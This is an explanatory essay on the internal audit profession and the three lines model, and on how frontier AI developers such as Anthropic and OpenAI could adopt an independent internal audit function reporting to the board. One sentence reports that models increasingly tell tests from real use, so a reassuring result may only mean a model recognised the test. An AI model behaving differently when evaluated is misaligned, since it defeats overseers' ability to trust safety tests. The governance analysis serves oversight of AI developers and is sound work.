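# The Three Lines Model and Internal Audit Independence as a Template for Reviewing AI Developers

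## Boards, management and what it means to give assurance

Internal audit is the part of a company that assesses, for the board of directors, whether its other checks work. Many large companies organise it under the three lines model, which separates the people who run the work, the specialists who advise and challenge them, and the internal auditors, who answer to the board. Several researchers now want developers of the most advanced AI systems to adopt the same model.

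In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) made one of the earliest cases for such a function. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discussed which risks to cover, whom to hire, how often to audit and what the auditors would need to look at. They trace the profession back to the 1930s and describe internal audit as standard in listed firms, financial services and the public sector. An AI company that set up an internal audit function would also adopt the profession's terms, some of which have narrower meanings than a general reader might expect.

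### What a board knows

The board of directors, at the top of a company, sets strategic priorities, is legally responsible for overseeing risk, and can replace the chief executive. Senior management, meaning the chief executive and the other top executives, runs the company from day to day. Boards delegate much of their detailed work to committees of directors. The head of internal audit, called the chief audit executive, normally reports to one of these, the audit committee. The *Glossary Comparison* (2024) from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, sets the IIA's new official definitions beside the old ones. It uses "board" to cover an audit committee as well as a full board.

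The board outranks management but knows less about the company. Non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. Schuett points out that those executives might tell the board what they think it wants to hear. He treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, here the board) delegates work to another (the agent, here the executives) who knows more about it and may want something different.

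Suppose the executives of an AI company report that a new model has passed its safety tests. A director can ask what the tests were, who ran them, and whether anyone left out a bad result, but the answers will come from the same executives.

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023. Directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and even lied to them, and some of those directors then had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. Schuett uses the episode as a cautionary example but warns that many details never became public, and he does not claim that an internal audit function would have changed the outcome. The case does show that the power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use to directors who cannot back up their account of the facts.

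Internal audit gives the board a separate source of information about risk. A chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk management, may already tell the board how large the risks are and what the company is doing about them. The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report, for instance by explaining flaws in the method behind the estimates. But more reports do not necessarily help. Schuett cites research on "assurance fatigue", which sets in when a board receives uncoordinated reports from compliance staff, quality controllers and outside auditors, and which can still leave some risks uncovered.

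The principal-agent problem remains even when internal audit gives the board a second source of information. Directors cannot watch the work of management or of the chief audit executive, who spends the week among the executives and sees the directors at meetings. Internal audit helps to the extent that the auditor's interests are closer to the board's than management's are, which depends on who hires and pays the auditor and who decides whether the auditor stays.

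### Risk, control and assurance

The IIA now defines risk as the positive or negative effect of uncertainty on objectives. In 2017 it defined risk, in terms closer to everyday speech, as the possibility of an event that will affect whether the organisation achieves its objectives, and measured it by impact and likelihood.

Both versions tie risk to objectives, which is slightly awkward for AI because the harms that worry Schuett fall largely on outsiders. For example, a terrorist might use a model to get instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. If an auditor reads "objectives" as the company's own, such a harm is a risk only if the company aims to avoid it or expects to suffer for it. An auditor can still use this definition if the board has written down the aim of avoiding such harms.

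A control is any action that management, the board or another party takes to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. At an AI developer, a control might be a classifier (a second program that screens the model's answers and blocks dangerous ones) or a rule that a safety committee must approve a model before its release. Residual risk is the auditors' term for the risk that remains after management has acted.

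The IIA defines assurance as a statement intended to raise stakeholders' confidence in an organisation's governance, risk management and control processes, measured against established criteria. Gomez and colleagues define it as evidence-backed statements that those processes are effective. The IIA expects an auditor's conclusion to indicate either satisfactory or unsatisfactory performance, so an auditor who reports unsatisfactory performance has still provided assurance, even if the conclusion does not reassure the board. The conclusion can also be stronger or weaker depending on how much the auditor was able to examine.

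An auditor compares what a company does with "established criteria", such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own policy, and any difference is a finding. An audit gives little assurance if the criteria require little of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, gives the example of a developer whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deploying a system. An auditor could easily confirm that claim without making anyone safer. The paper therefore proposes that auditors apply outside standards, including informal best practice, as well as checking the company's own claims.

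### Written rules and working controls

Auditors ask whether a control would deal with the risk if everyone followed it (design effectiveness) and whether it works that way in practice (operating effectiveness).

Suppose an AI developer has a written rule that staff keep the logs of every flagged conversation for 90 days, so that they can reconstruct what happened when someone misuses its model. An auditor reads the rule, decides that 90 days is long enough for an investigation, and concludes that the design is sound. The auditor then asks for the logs of twenty conversations that staff flagged last month and finds that the control doesn't work in practice, because an automatic clean-up deleted fourteen of them after a week.

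Gomez and colleagues include a related finding in a fictional audit report written to show the format. In it, the logs record too little of each conversation for a proper investigation, and the company deletes key data under its standard retention rule before investigators can get to it. Nobody broke a rule, so the fault lies in the design of the company's procedures. An auditor who checked only whether staff followed those procedures would have found no problem.

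Gomez and colleagues cite the real case of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, so a reviewer who read only the documents could have been satisfied. But it had not patched known software vulnerabilities, and attackers used them.

The same gap can exist at the top of an AI company. Schuett describes a board that believes the company's safety policy is effective without knowing that the company never implemented parts of it. To find that out, someone has to interview staff, sit in on meetings and examine records, not just read the policy.

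### Two meanings of "internal audit"

Schuett distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". In corporate governance, it is a specific function, usually a team, that evaluates whether the company's risk management, control and governance processes are adequate and effective. The function is organisationally independent of senior management and reports to the board. Elsewhere, including in much of the AI literature, the term means any audit that insiders carry out, whatever they look at and whomever they report to.

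An engineering group that checks a colleague's model against a list of requirements and sends the result to the head of research is doing an internal audit only in the loose sense. Even if the work is excellent, the head of research can shelve it and the board may never see it. Anthropic has a team with an explicit mandate to demonstrate ways in which the company's alignment strategies could fail (alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend). Schuett suggests the team's testing as a possible model for internal auditors, but does not count the team as an internal audit function.

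A company can also hire an outside firm to supply its whole internal audit function, which the IIA calls full outsourcing. The auditors are then outsiders, but the function is still internal audit in the governance sense because it works for the company's board. Schuett reports that Birhane and colleagues (2024) instead classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the company. By that definition, METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, would have been an internal auditor when it tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. From here on, "internal audit" means the function that reports to the board.

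### Audits, evaluations and red teams

The most familiar external audit is the financial audit, in which an outside firm such as KPMG or EY checks whether a company has prepared its accounts according to a recognised accounting standard. Brundage and colleagues want something comparable for AI safety. Outside experts with deep access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. The board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, and everyone else would receive a summary or redacted version. Internal audit, by contrast, works primarily for the board, and investors and the public may never learn what it found.

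A model evaluation measures how well a model does on a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, so an audit can contain evaluations. A board cannot learn from a score alone whether the staff picked the right tasks or whether anyone acted on a bad result. Schuett notes that the people who test a model during training are often those building it, and that they have strong incentives to develop and deploy quickly. He would have internal auditors look at how the company chooses its evaluations and sit in when staff discuss what the results mean.

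A red team is invited to try to make the model produce something harmful or to break into the company's systems, and it writes up what it attempted and what happened. According to Gomez and colleagues, an auditor would use this write-up to judge how serious the successful attacks were, then check that the company fixed the underlying cause and did not merely block the particular prompts the red team had used. If the red team finds nothing, the auditor has to find out whether the defences were strong or the team had little time and a narrow brief.

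### Developers who judge their own safeguards

Schuett defines a frontier AI developer as any organisation that develops general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. His usual examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues also include developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. They count a company as a developer if it trains such models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do, but not if it only builds a product on someone else's model.

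Many of these developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it requires at each capability level. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most such risk management remains voluntary. The company tests a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, for example, and compares the result with a threshold it has set in advance. If the model crosses the threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards, and somebody has to decide whether the ones in place are strong enough.

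The person who judges whether safeguards are adequate usually works for the company. Schuett found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 frameworks and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework all include a commitment to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are inadequate for the model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and may come to treat the framework as a box-ticking exercise. Brundage and colleagues describe the same conflict in safety teams, which face pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Ambiguous test results also make it easier to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a reassuring result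 could mean that the model is safe or only that it recognised the test.

People may have an incentive without acting on it, and a careless release can hurt the company too. Alphabet's shares fell 9%, losing about $100 billion in market value, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But anyone could see those mistakes. Fear of embarrassment is weak protection against a failure like helping someone build a biological weapon, because the safeguard may look adequate for years until somebody gets past it, and most of the harm would then fall on people who own no Alphabet shares.

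There is some evidence that independent review helps. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. It is unclear from these cases whether the developers had overlooked the problems out of bias or because no one checks their own work well. The remedy for both is much the same, namely a reviewer with no stake in the release.

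Calling an AI developer's reviewer "independent" reveals little about how far to trust the review. It also matters what the reviewer may see, who pays for the review, and who can remove the reviewer. An auditor who may read only the company's policies can judge their design but has to guess whether the company follows them. If management sets the auditor's budget, a harsh report this year can lead to a smaller team next year. An auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss has a further reason to be lenient.

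## The three lines model and its critics

In the three lines model, the people who run the work are the first line and own its risks, the risk and compliance specialists are the second, and internal audit is the third. Until 2020 most people called the model the "three lines of defense".

### From banking to every kind of organisation

Nobody is sure where the model came from. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), who defend it with reservations, mention theories that it began in the military, sport or quality control. In 1999 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, suggested a similar approach to overseeing risk. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in either a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl.

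The best-known early version, the IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), adapts its diagram from guidance that European associations of internal auditors and risk managers had written on an EU company law directive. The IIA was responding to a problem in large companies, which had acquired risk managers, compliance officers, quality inspectors and fraud investigators whose combined work left some risks uncovered and checked others twice. In the worst cases, the IIA wrote, these groups did little more than argue about whose job something was.

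The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–09 because regulators wanted banks to control risk better and began to recommend it. Huibers (2015) reported that 75% of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries said their organisation followed the IIA's version. Bantleon and colleagues (2021) surveyed 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and found that 88% said the same, including 96% of those at financial institutions. Because the auditors were describing their own employers, the surveys show how widely organisations claim to use the model but little about how well they apply it.

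### The six principles of 2020

In 2020 the IIA rewrote the scheme around six principles:

1. Governance needs a board that answers to stakeholders, managers who act and take risks to meet objectives, and an independent internal audit function that provides assurance and advice.
2. The board makes sure that suitable structures exist and that the organisation's aims match its stakeholders' priorities. It gives management resources and authority, and it sets up and oversees internal audit.
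3. Management holds both the first-line and the second-line roles. It may blend them or keep them apart, but managing risk remains part of the first line's job.
4. Internal audit gives assurance and advice on whether governance and risk management are adequate and effective. It may take account of assurance from others.
5. Internal audit is independent of management. This requires accountability to the board, unrestricted access to people, resources and data, and freedom from interference.
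6. All the roles together create and protect value when they communicate and cooperate.

The IIA dropped the word "defense" from the model's name because it thought the word too narrow. *Important update Three Lines Model*, from IIA Netherlands, quotes Richard Chambers, then the IIA's chief executive, as saying that risk management goes beyond "mere defense". A bank, for example, has to accept the risk of some bad loans to earn money from lending.

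The new diagram also put the first and second lines together in a box marked "management", though the IIA had already described second-line units in 2013 as management functions by nature, which could not give a board truly independent analysis. The guidance on separating the lines changed more. The 2013 paper said that risk management is normally strongest with three separate and clearly identified lines, and treated merged lines as an exception, mainly for small organisations. Under the 2020 version, a team or even one person may hold first-line and second-line roles at once. The lines are now roles rather than departments, and they all operate at the same time.

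The Three Lines Model made cooperation a separate principle, although the 2013 paper had also asked for coordination. The IIA now wants internal auditors to have regular contact with management, arguing that "independence does not imply isolation". It hopes they will be trusted advisers to the organisation as well as its examiners, which is in some tension with the rules that keep the chief audit executive independent.

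In September 2024 the IIA updated the model's wording to match the glossary of its new professional standards, but did not change the six principles. The most notable change is to the definition of assurance. In 2020 the IIA defined it as "independent confirmation and confidence", yet wrote in the same paper that managers provide assurance about their own work. The 2024 definition avoids this contradiction by not requiring the person who gives assurance to be independent.

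### Combined assurance

Combined assurance means coordinating everyone who reports to the board on risk, including managers, specialists, internal auditors and outside firms, so that directors can see who has checked each risk and how thoroughly. The IIA's model does not use the term, but it relies on the same idea. In 2013 the IIA pointed out that professional standards already required chief audit executives to share information and coordinate with other internal and external assurance providers.

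Suppose a bank's chief audit executive lists the bank's main risks and who examined each one last year. The security team, a consultancy and internal audit all tested the login system, but nobody examined the supplier that stores copies of customer records. Internal audit can rely on the consultancy's test of the login system, if the work was good enough, and send its own people to the supplier.

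Combined assurance can mislead a board that only counts reports. The board may receive three reports that the bank's loans are sound, all based on the same figures from the lending desk. The IIA values managers' reports for the managers' direct knowledge, but places the greatest confidence in internal audit because it is independent of management.

### One loan through the three lines

Suppose an engineering company asks its bank for £5 million to build a second factory. The board has already decided how much credit risk the bank will accept overall, and has delegated individual loans to management. (The amounts and approval limits here are invented, and real banks set their own.)

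The lending desk is the first line. A loan officer reads the company's accounts, visits the site and works out whether the company can repay. The desk decides whether to pursue the customer and what interest rate to offer. At this bank it can approve loans of up to £1 million on its own, but it can only recommend larger ones. It still owns the risk of a larger loan after the specialists have agreed to it. The desk reports to the board through the chief executive, who tells the board how much the bank has lent, what it expects to earn and which borrowers have fallen behind.

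The credit-risk unit, in the second line, has to approve this loan because of its size. An analyst notices that the customer's forecast depends on an unsigned order. The unit can refuse the loan or insist on collateral, because management has given it that power. It can also advise the desk to charge more or to train its officers to read forecasts better, but the desk decides whether to do so. The chief risk officer tells the board how risky the bank's loans are overall and how often lending desks ask for exceptions to the rules.

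In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) write that such a unit sets the controls the business must build into its procedures, and may review transactions in more detail where staff turnover is unusually high or where errors and corrections accumulate.

Internal audit has no vote on the loan. Each year the auditors assess which parts of the bank carry the most residual risk and propose an audit plan to the board. If corporate lending ranks high, they might pull the files of forty large loans. Suppose they find that the credit-risk unit approved fifteen of them within an hour of receiving a two-hundred-page file. The auditors draw their own conclusions, but they cannot cancel the loans or discipline anyone. They can recommend a minimum standard of review, and management decides how to respond. The chief audit executive tells the audit committee,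 without other executives present if necessary, that the bank's second check on large loans often fails in practice.

If the auditors had helped run the approval process the year before, they would have to decline this audit. The IIA says the board should then get its assurance from a qualified third party. An auditor with a veto over loans would have the same problem, because an audit would eventually cover the auditor's own decisions.

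Arndorfer and Minto note that internal audit can offer only a periodic assessment, whereas the people doing the work can check every transaction as it happens. Auditors may not review a loan until months after the bank has paid out the money. Most of the protection against a bad loan therefore comes from the lending desk, which also has the most to gain from making the loan.

### Blurred boundaries

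In the loan example, it is obvious which line each person belongs to, but in a real company it often isn't. *The three lines of defence: a health warning*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, observes that it is easy to place a bond trader or an internal auditor but much harder to place information security, or the risk specialists who work in a business unit. Official guidance has been inconsistent. RAAS Consulting (2016) reports that the Basel Committee's 2012 guidance put human resources, finance and technology in the second line. The IIA's 2020 version puts support functions such as human resources in the first line.

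Automation makes it harder to sort work into the three lines. Compliance staff once reviewed transactions afterwards, but as ICAEW's *Unpicking the Three Lines* notes, software now often reviews them continuously, alongside the business. Some banks have responded by changing the model. HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander are among those that have added intermediate lines or assigned staff by activity instead of by department, according to *The three lines of defence: a Sisyphean labour?*, also on Risk.net. Dealers told the site that placing risk controllers inside the first line had been costly and left it top-heavy.

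*Evolution reassessing our lines of defence*, from the UK's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, replies that arguments over boundaries may be healthy, since a company that cannot agree who manages a risk needs to have that discussion. This is reasonable if the company settles the argument before the risk materialises.

The 2020 revision deals with the sorting problem fairly well. Because the lines now describe roles, a security team can do first-line work when it runs the company's firewall and second-line work when it reviews how another team stores passwords. But if the team also reviews its own firewall, it fills both roles and the company gets no second opinion. The IIA permits this arrangement and relies on the board and management to notice when it is unwise.

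### A second line that works for management

The credit-risk unit in the example challenges the lending desk, but both work for the same chief executive. Arndorfer and Minto observe that most risk functions formally report to the board but deal with senior management day to day. Over time, specialists who work closely with risk-takers may come to share their views.

Independence alone would not be enough. Arndorfer and Minto add that second-line staff may lack the expertise to challenge a complicated valuation, and that banks still pay people considerably more to take risks than to control them. At Société Générale, control staff repeatedly queried a trader's irregular positions but accepted his false explanations. Zhivitskaya (2015), in *The practice of risk oversight since the global financial crisis*, drew on 61 interviews and 17 weeks inside major financial institutions in London. She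 warns that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

The IIA concedes that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. A board can still give the chief risk officer direct access to it, and the law requires this at some regulated financial institutions. Such access is useful because it lets the officer warn directors when the chief executive would rather not, but it doesn't help an analyst who cannot follow a trader's explanation.

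The model relies on internal audit for independent judgement, but internal auditors can also lack expertise. Arndorfer and Minto argue that an audit plan is only as good as the auditors' understanding of where the risks are, and auditors who misjudge this will spend the year examining the wrong departments.

First-line incentives are another weakness, and the six principles do not mention pay. Arndorfer and Minto point out that banks used to pay risk-takers mainly for hitting financial targets. They suggest smaller bonuses, paid only once an employee has met a control objective. Without a change like this, a loan officer who turns down a doubtful customer may earn less than a colleague who accepts one.

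### A false sense of security

The harshest criticism came from the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. Both Houses of Parliament appointed it in 2012 to examine the standards and culture of British banks, after investigations into the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that many banks had adopted the three lines with regulators' encouragement, and that the system appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The Commission said that banks had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, that their risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the front line, and that much of the system had become a box-ticking exercise.

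This might happen with the factory loan. The loan officer might be a little less careful because the credit-risk unit will look at the file. The analyst there might assume that the desk knows its customer and that internal audit will catch any pattern of mistakes. The loan may then get less scrutiny than one careful lender would have given it. Davies and Zhivitskaya record the common complaint that nobody is really in charge when several people are.

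The Commission has strong evidence of what went wrong but weaker evidence of the cause. It examined an industry after several scandals, and it did not measure how similar banks without the three lines would have done. It also hedges its finding ("appears to have"). Still, it heard from the people who ran these banks, and its account of how the model failed is specific and plausible.

Defenders of the model blame the institutions that use it. Daisley, McGuire and colleagues argue in *Whose Line Is It Anyway*, written for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, that the foundations are sound and that institutions get poor results because they adopt the model half-heartedly. Some surely do, but the same defence could be made after any failure, because an investigator can always find some part of the model that the company neglected. And if large, well-funded banks struggled to apply the model properly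 even with regulators watching them, that counts against the design to some extent.

The Commission wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have their own direct access to the board and much stronger protection for their independence. It also wanted banks to assign every key responsibility to a named senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work. It did not ask banks to abandon the three lines. In *Risk management and internal audit*, the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors interprets these recommendations as an attempt to make the lines properly separate.

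Seven years later the IIA moved partly in the opposite direction by allowing companies to blend the first two lines. Its revision makes clear that the first line remains responsible for managing risk whatever the specialists do, so the first line can no longer use them as an excuse. But a "line" is a large group of people, and the six principles do not require a company to name anyone as responsible. The Commission's remedy seems better on this point.

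### Four lines, or five

Arndorfer and Minto would add a fourth line, consisting of the company's external auditors and its supervisors (the public authorities that oversee banks and insurers). They argue that the IIA designed its model for organisations in general, whereas a bank's failure can damage the whole financial system and outsiders already examine banks. Supervisors, external auditors and internal auditors would form a triangle and share information. A supervisor might learn from internal audit that a bank's lending controls are weak, and the external auditor might learn from the supervisor which valuations to question.

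Arndorfer and Minto acknowledge that sharing information has risks and can make controls less effective, and they want rules on who may see what. One bank's internal auditors might reveal something confidential about another bank, and people who know that their reports will be shared more widely may change their behaviour for the worse.

The IIA had already written in 2013 that external auditors and regulators can be considered additional lines of defense when a company coordinates them effectively, but it warned that they generally gather less extensive information about risk than the company's own three lines do. The 2020 version shows them beside the company as external assurance providers, which recognises their contribution but does not give them the closer role that Arndorfer and Minto want.

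A company cannot dismiss its supervisor, which gives the supervisor a clear advantage over everyone inside the company. But counting a public authority among a company's own defences is risky. The Parliamentary Commission found that banks had appeared to outsource their responsibility to the regulator, treating compliance with detailed rules as proof of good conduct. Giving the regulator a numbered line in a bank's own diagram might encourage that habit.

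Leech and Hanlon (2016) propose five "lines of assurance", with separate lines for the chief executive's team and the board. The appeal of this scheme is that its lines include the people with the most power over risk. The IIA accepts that the board's roles logically form a line too, but leaves them unnumbered to avoid confusion. The IIA's principles already make the board accountable for oversight, so the extra numbers would probably change little.

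Davies and Zhivitskaya think that adding more lines would overcomplicate the model, and report that neither firms nor regulators want to change its structure. They call it "the most carefully articulated risk management system that has so far been developed". This defends the model against its rivals, but only to a limited extent, because they also describe its effectiveness as untested. Power and colleagues (2013) likewise found that the model did not rest on clear evidence.

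Better evidence will be hard to get because researchers cannot randomly assign banks to use the model or not, and companies apply it so differently that two claiming to follow it may have little in common. Salimbeni (2025) notes in *The Three Lines of Defence* that regulators around the world expect companies to use the model and that many organisations still suffer failures of risk management. With adoption this widespread, some users would suffer such failures even if the model worked reasonably well.

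## Who would hold each role inside an AI developer

The Three Lines Model is widely used, but AI developers did not appear to have adopted it when Schuett (2022) reviewed their public documents for *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. He found no mention of it in large technology companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission or their other publications, and no sign of it at medium-sized research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind. He then worked out who would hold each line if these developers adopted the model.

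| Line | Large technology company | Medium-sized research lab |
|---|---|---|
| First | Managers of individual AI products, up to the executive in charge of product development | Leaders of individual research projects, up to the executive in charge of research |
| Second | The existing risk management team, with a wider brief, plus legal and compliance staff | A new risk team, or people elsewhere who take on the work, plus legal and compliance staff |
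| Third | The existing internal audit function, with a sub-team or at least one person working on AI | A new internal audit function, or at least one person |

### Research leads, risk managers and auditors

In Schuett's scheme, responsibility starts with the person who leads work on a particular model or, if the AI is only one part of a product, with the leader of that part. For example, the research lead for WaveNet, a speech model inside Google Assistant, would be the first person responsible for WaveNet's risks. Managers of broader areas come next, and the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer has ultimate responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility between two executives, because that can dilute it.

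These people choose the safety measures and carry them out. They might search databases of past AI incidents for risks they had missed, train the model further on carefully chosen examples, or let customers use it only through an interface that keeps the model on the company's computers.

The second line supplies expertise that a research lead may lack, such as knowledge of the EU's AI Act or of how to attack a safety filter to test it. It also drafts policies and trains staff. Most large technology companies already had a risk management team, but Schuett observed that these teams dealt mainly with business risks such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. He would expand the existing team's job rather than set up a separate AI team, because a separate team could make it unclear who was responsible.

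Lawyers can belong to the first or second line. A lawyer who writes an opinion on whether a release is legal, and leaves the decision to others, is in the second line. Schuett puts the legal team in the first line if it is responsible for making sure the company complies.

More surprisingly, Schuett suggests that companies generally avoid giving second-line roles to technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which seem like natural candidates. He found that these teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. A frontier developer would find this advice hard to follow, because its safety researchers are often the people who know most about what a model can do, and a risk manager who cannot understand their work will struggle to challenge anyone. It would probably be better to give some of those researchers an explicit second-line role and make sure they know they have it.

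Schuett gives internal audit a broad remit. The auditors could check whether the company complies with a law or its own principles, examine a model and its training data, or search for risks that nobody has listed. They could hire a red team to find out whether the first two lines missed something. They could also look for loopholes in the company's rules, such as ways a researcher could avoid a requirement to assess a project's social impact. They would also assess how well the company had implemented the three lines.

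Schuett adds that an ethics board could take on some third-line work if it is part of the organisation but independent of management. His examples of ethics boards are Microsoft's Aether Committee and Facebook's Oversight Board. Such a board would need access to records and time to examine them. A panel of professors that meets a few times a year is unlikely to discover that a monitoring system has stopped working.

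### The argument for an internal auditor

Two years later, Schuett argued for the third line on its own. His reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The risks of frontier models are hard to assess.
2. The people who assess them have reasons to find the safeguards adequate.
3. The board makes decisions using information that executives give it.
4. So the board needs an independent check on that information.

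The first premise is largely sound. Many of the risks are unprecedented, so developers have few past accidents to learn from and often rely on forecasts. They cannot test for every capability, and some capabilities are discovered long after a model's release. Most tests also show only how a model behaves, not why. Schuett notes that risk assessment methods are much more sophisticated in nuclear power and aviation than in AI.

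Later evidence supports him. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies for the organisation SaferAI. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Nine scored zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%.

But this premise also weakens the conclusion, because an auditor faces the same uncertainty as everyone else. If the company has never defined an acceptable level of risk, the auditor cannot report that a model exceeds it.

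Schuett mostly proposes that the auditor examine the company's methods. To judge the company's choice of tests, an auditor could use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to learn which tests other developers run. An auditor could also try to predict later test results from earlier ones, to see how much anyone should infer from them. Neither task requires a better estimate of the risk than the company's own. Auditors have a firmer basis for judging security, because they can compare the company's practices with existing standards for secure software.

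The second premise concerns incentives, and the high cost of a pause is the clearest example. In 2022 Schuett considered the objection that companies are careful when it matters, since most risk management failures occur when little is at stake and developers assess their most advanced models extensively before release. He accepted that this might be true in obvious cases. But he was less confident that a company's practices would withstand human error or deliberate attempts to get around them, and he did not want to rely on companies taking more care as the stakes rise. His caution seems right, although neither he nor his critics can say how often incentives have distorted a safety decision.

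The third premise has become more important as boards have gained formal powers over safety. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the board to overrule senior management, and Anthropic's required the board to approve changes to it. Schuett concludes that directors who take part in such decisions need independent information about them.

Even if all three premises are true, the independent check doesn't have to be internal audit. An outside firm could report to the board instead. Schuett replies that outsiders may lack context, that companies may not want to show them unfinished research, and that external audits usually give only a snapshot. The first two points are reasonable. The third is weaker, because internal audits also describe a company at one moment and go out of date. As Gomez and colleagues note, the real advantage of internal auditors is that they stay close to the teams they audit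 and can check whether the company fixed a problem. Schuett treats external audit as a complement to internal audit.

He also answers companies that think they already have an equivalent. He says some of their staff may do similar tasks, but as far as he knows, assessing whether risk management works is not their main responsibility, and they are not organisationally independent of management.

Schuett considers the chance to uncover ineffective practices one of the best arguments for adopting the three lines model. He is more cautious about his claim that the model would close gaps where nobody manages a risk. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused problems, contains several classed as moderate or severe, but there is no public data on how many arose from unclear responsibilities. He also doubts that the model would do much to help a lab hire risk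 managers or borrow more cheaply.

Before Schuett's 2024 article, researchers had barely discussed internal audit at AI developers. The only earlier study he found that mentioned it was a 2023 survey he had run with colleagues. It asked experts about good safety and governance practices at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks). According to Stelling and colleagues, the survey found broad support for many of the practices that they later used as criteria. Expert support is a reason to take a proposal seriously, but the experts had no example of an AI developer where internal audit had worked.

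### SaferAI's list of roles

SaferAI's criteria overlap a good deal with the three lines. They draw on a 2025 framework by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Under the criteria, a company should have people who own each risk and a clear procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. It should also have a risk officer and advisers who can challenge management, and both internal and external auditors. The board should oversee all of them, preferably through a risk committee.

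SaferAI's scheme divides the lines into smaller parts, making gaps easier to see. A company might claim to have a second line because it employs safety specialists. Under SaferAI's criteria, it would also have to show that an executive leads the risk work, that a central team coordinates it, and that someone can challenge decisions. The scheme also covers who owns each risk, which the IIA's six principles leave to the company.

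The median company scored 20% on risk governance. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 75% if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. This gap was wider than in the other three areas they examined. They suggest this is because companies can already copy the risk officer roles and audit functions that banks use, whereas no one has yet worked out how to measure some of the risks of frontier AI.

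This is plausible, but the 75% would combine promises from very different companies. G42, which has ties to the government of the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its management risk committee, the only dedicated one among the twelve. Microsoft was the only company that explicitly made senior executives the owners of risks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

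Their scores also measure what companies have written rather than what they do. A developer could score badly because its framework omits an excellent risk team, or score well for describing a committee that rarely meets.

### Anthropic's scaling officer

Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives a central role to a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy they assessed, the company writes one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, and sends both to the chief executive and the officer. These two decide whether to proceed and share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect some of Anthropic's directors.

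The officer approves relevant training and release decisions and oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether that work has enough resources. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this was a first-line or a second-line job. It appears to be both, because approving a release is a management decision, which belongs to the first line, and overseeing other people's compliance is typically second-line work. The IIA's 2020 principles allow one person to do both.

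But the officer could not also be the internal auditor, because the audits would cover the officer's own approvals. Anthropic partly recognises this problem in its policy. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer, but the company also promised a way to escalate reports about the officer's own conduct to the board.

The Trust is somewhat independent of the executives, but it receives the same reports as the board, and management's staff wrote them. If the staff left out a bad test result, the trustees would not learn of it from the reports.

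### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is more clearly a second-line body. It reviews the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The leadership decides, and can do so without the group's participation. The group's members may be frank, but an internal auditor would review both their advice and the decisions of the leaders they advise.

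Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee and 50% for its ability to challenge management. The difference seems fair, because a company that is allowed to bypass its advisers has a weaker check than one that must consult them.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the company's leadership. It can demand information, review decisions and, where necessary, reverse them. These powers earned OpenAI another 90%, the joint highest score for board oversight. The committee is part of the board, which the three lines are supposed to serve, so it isn't one of the lines itself.

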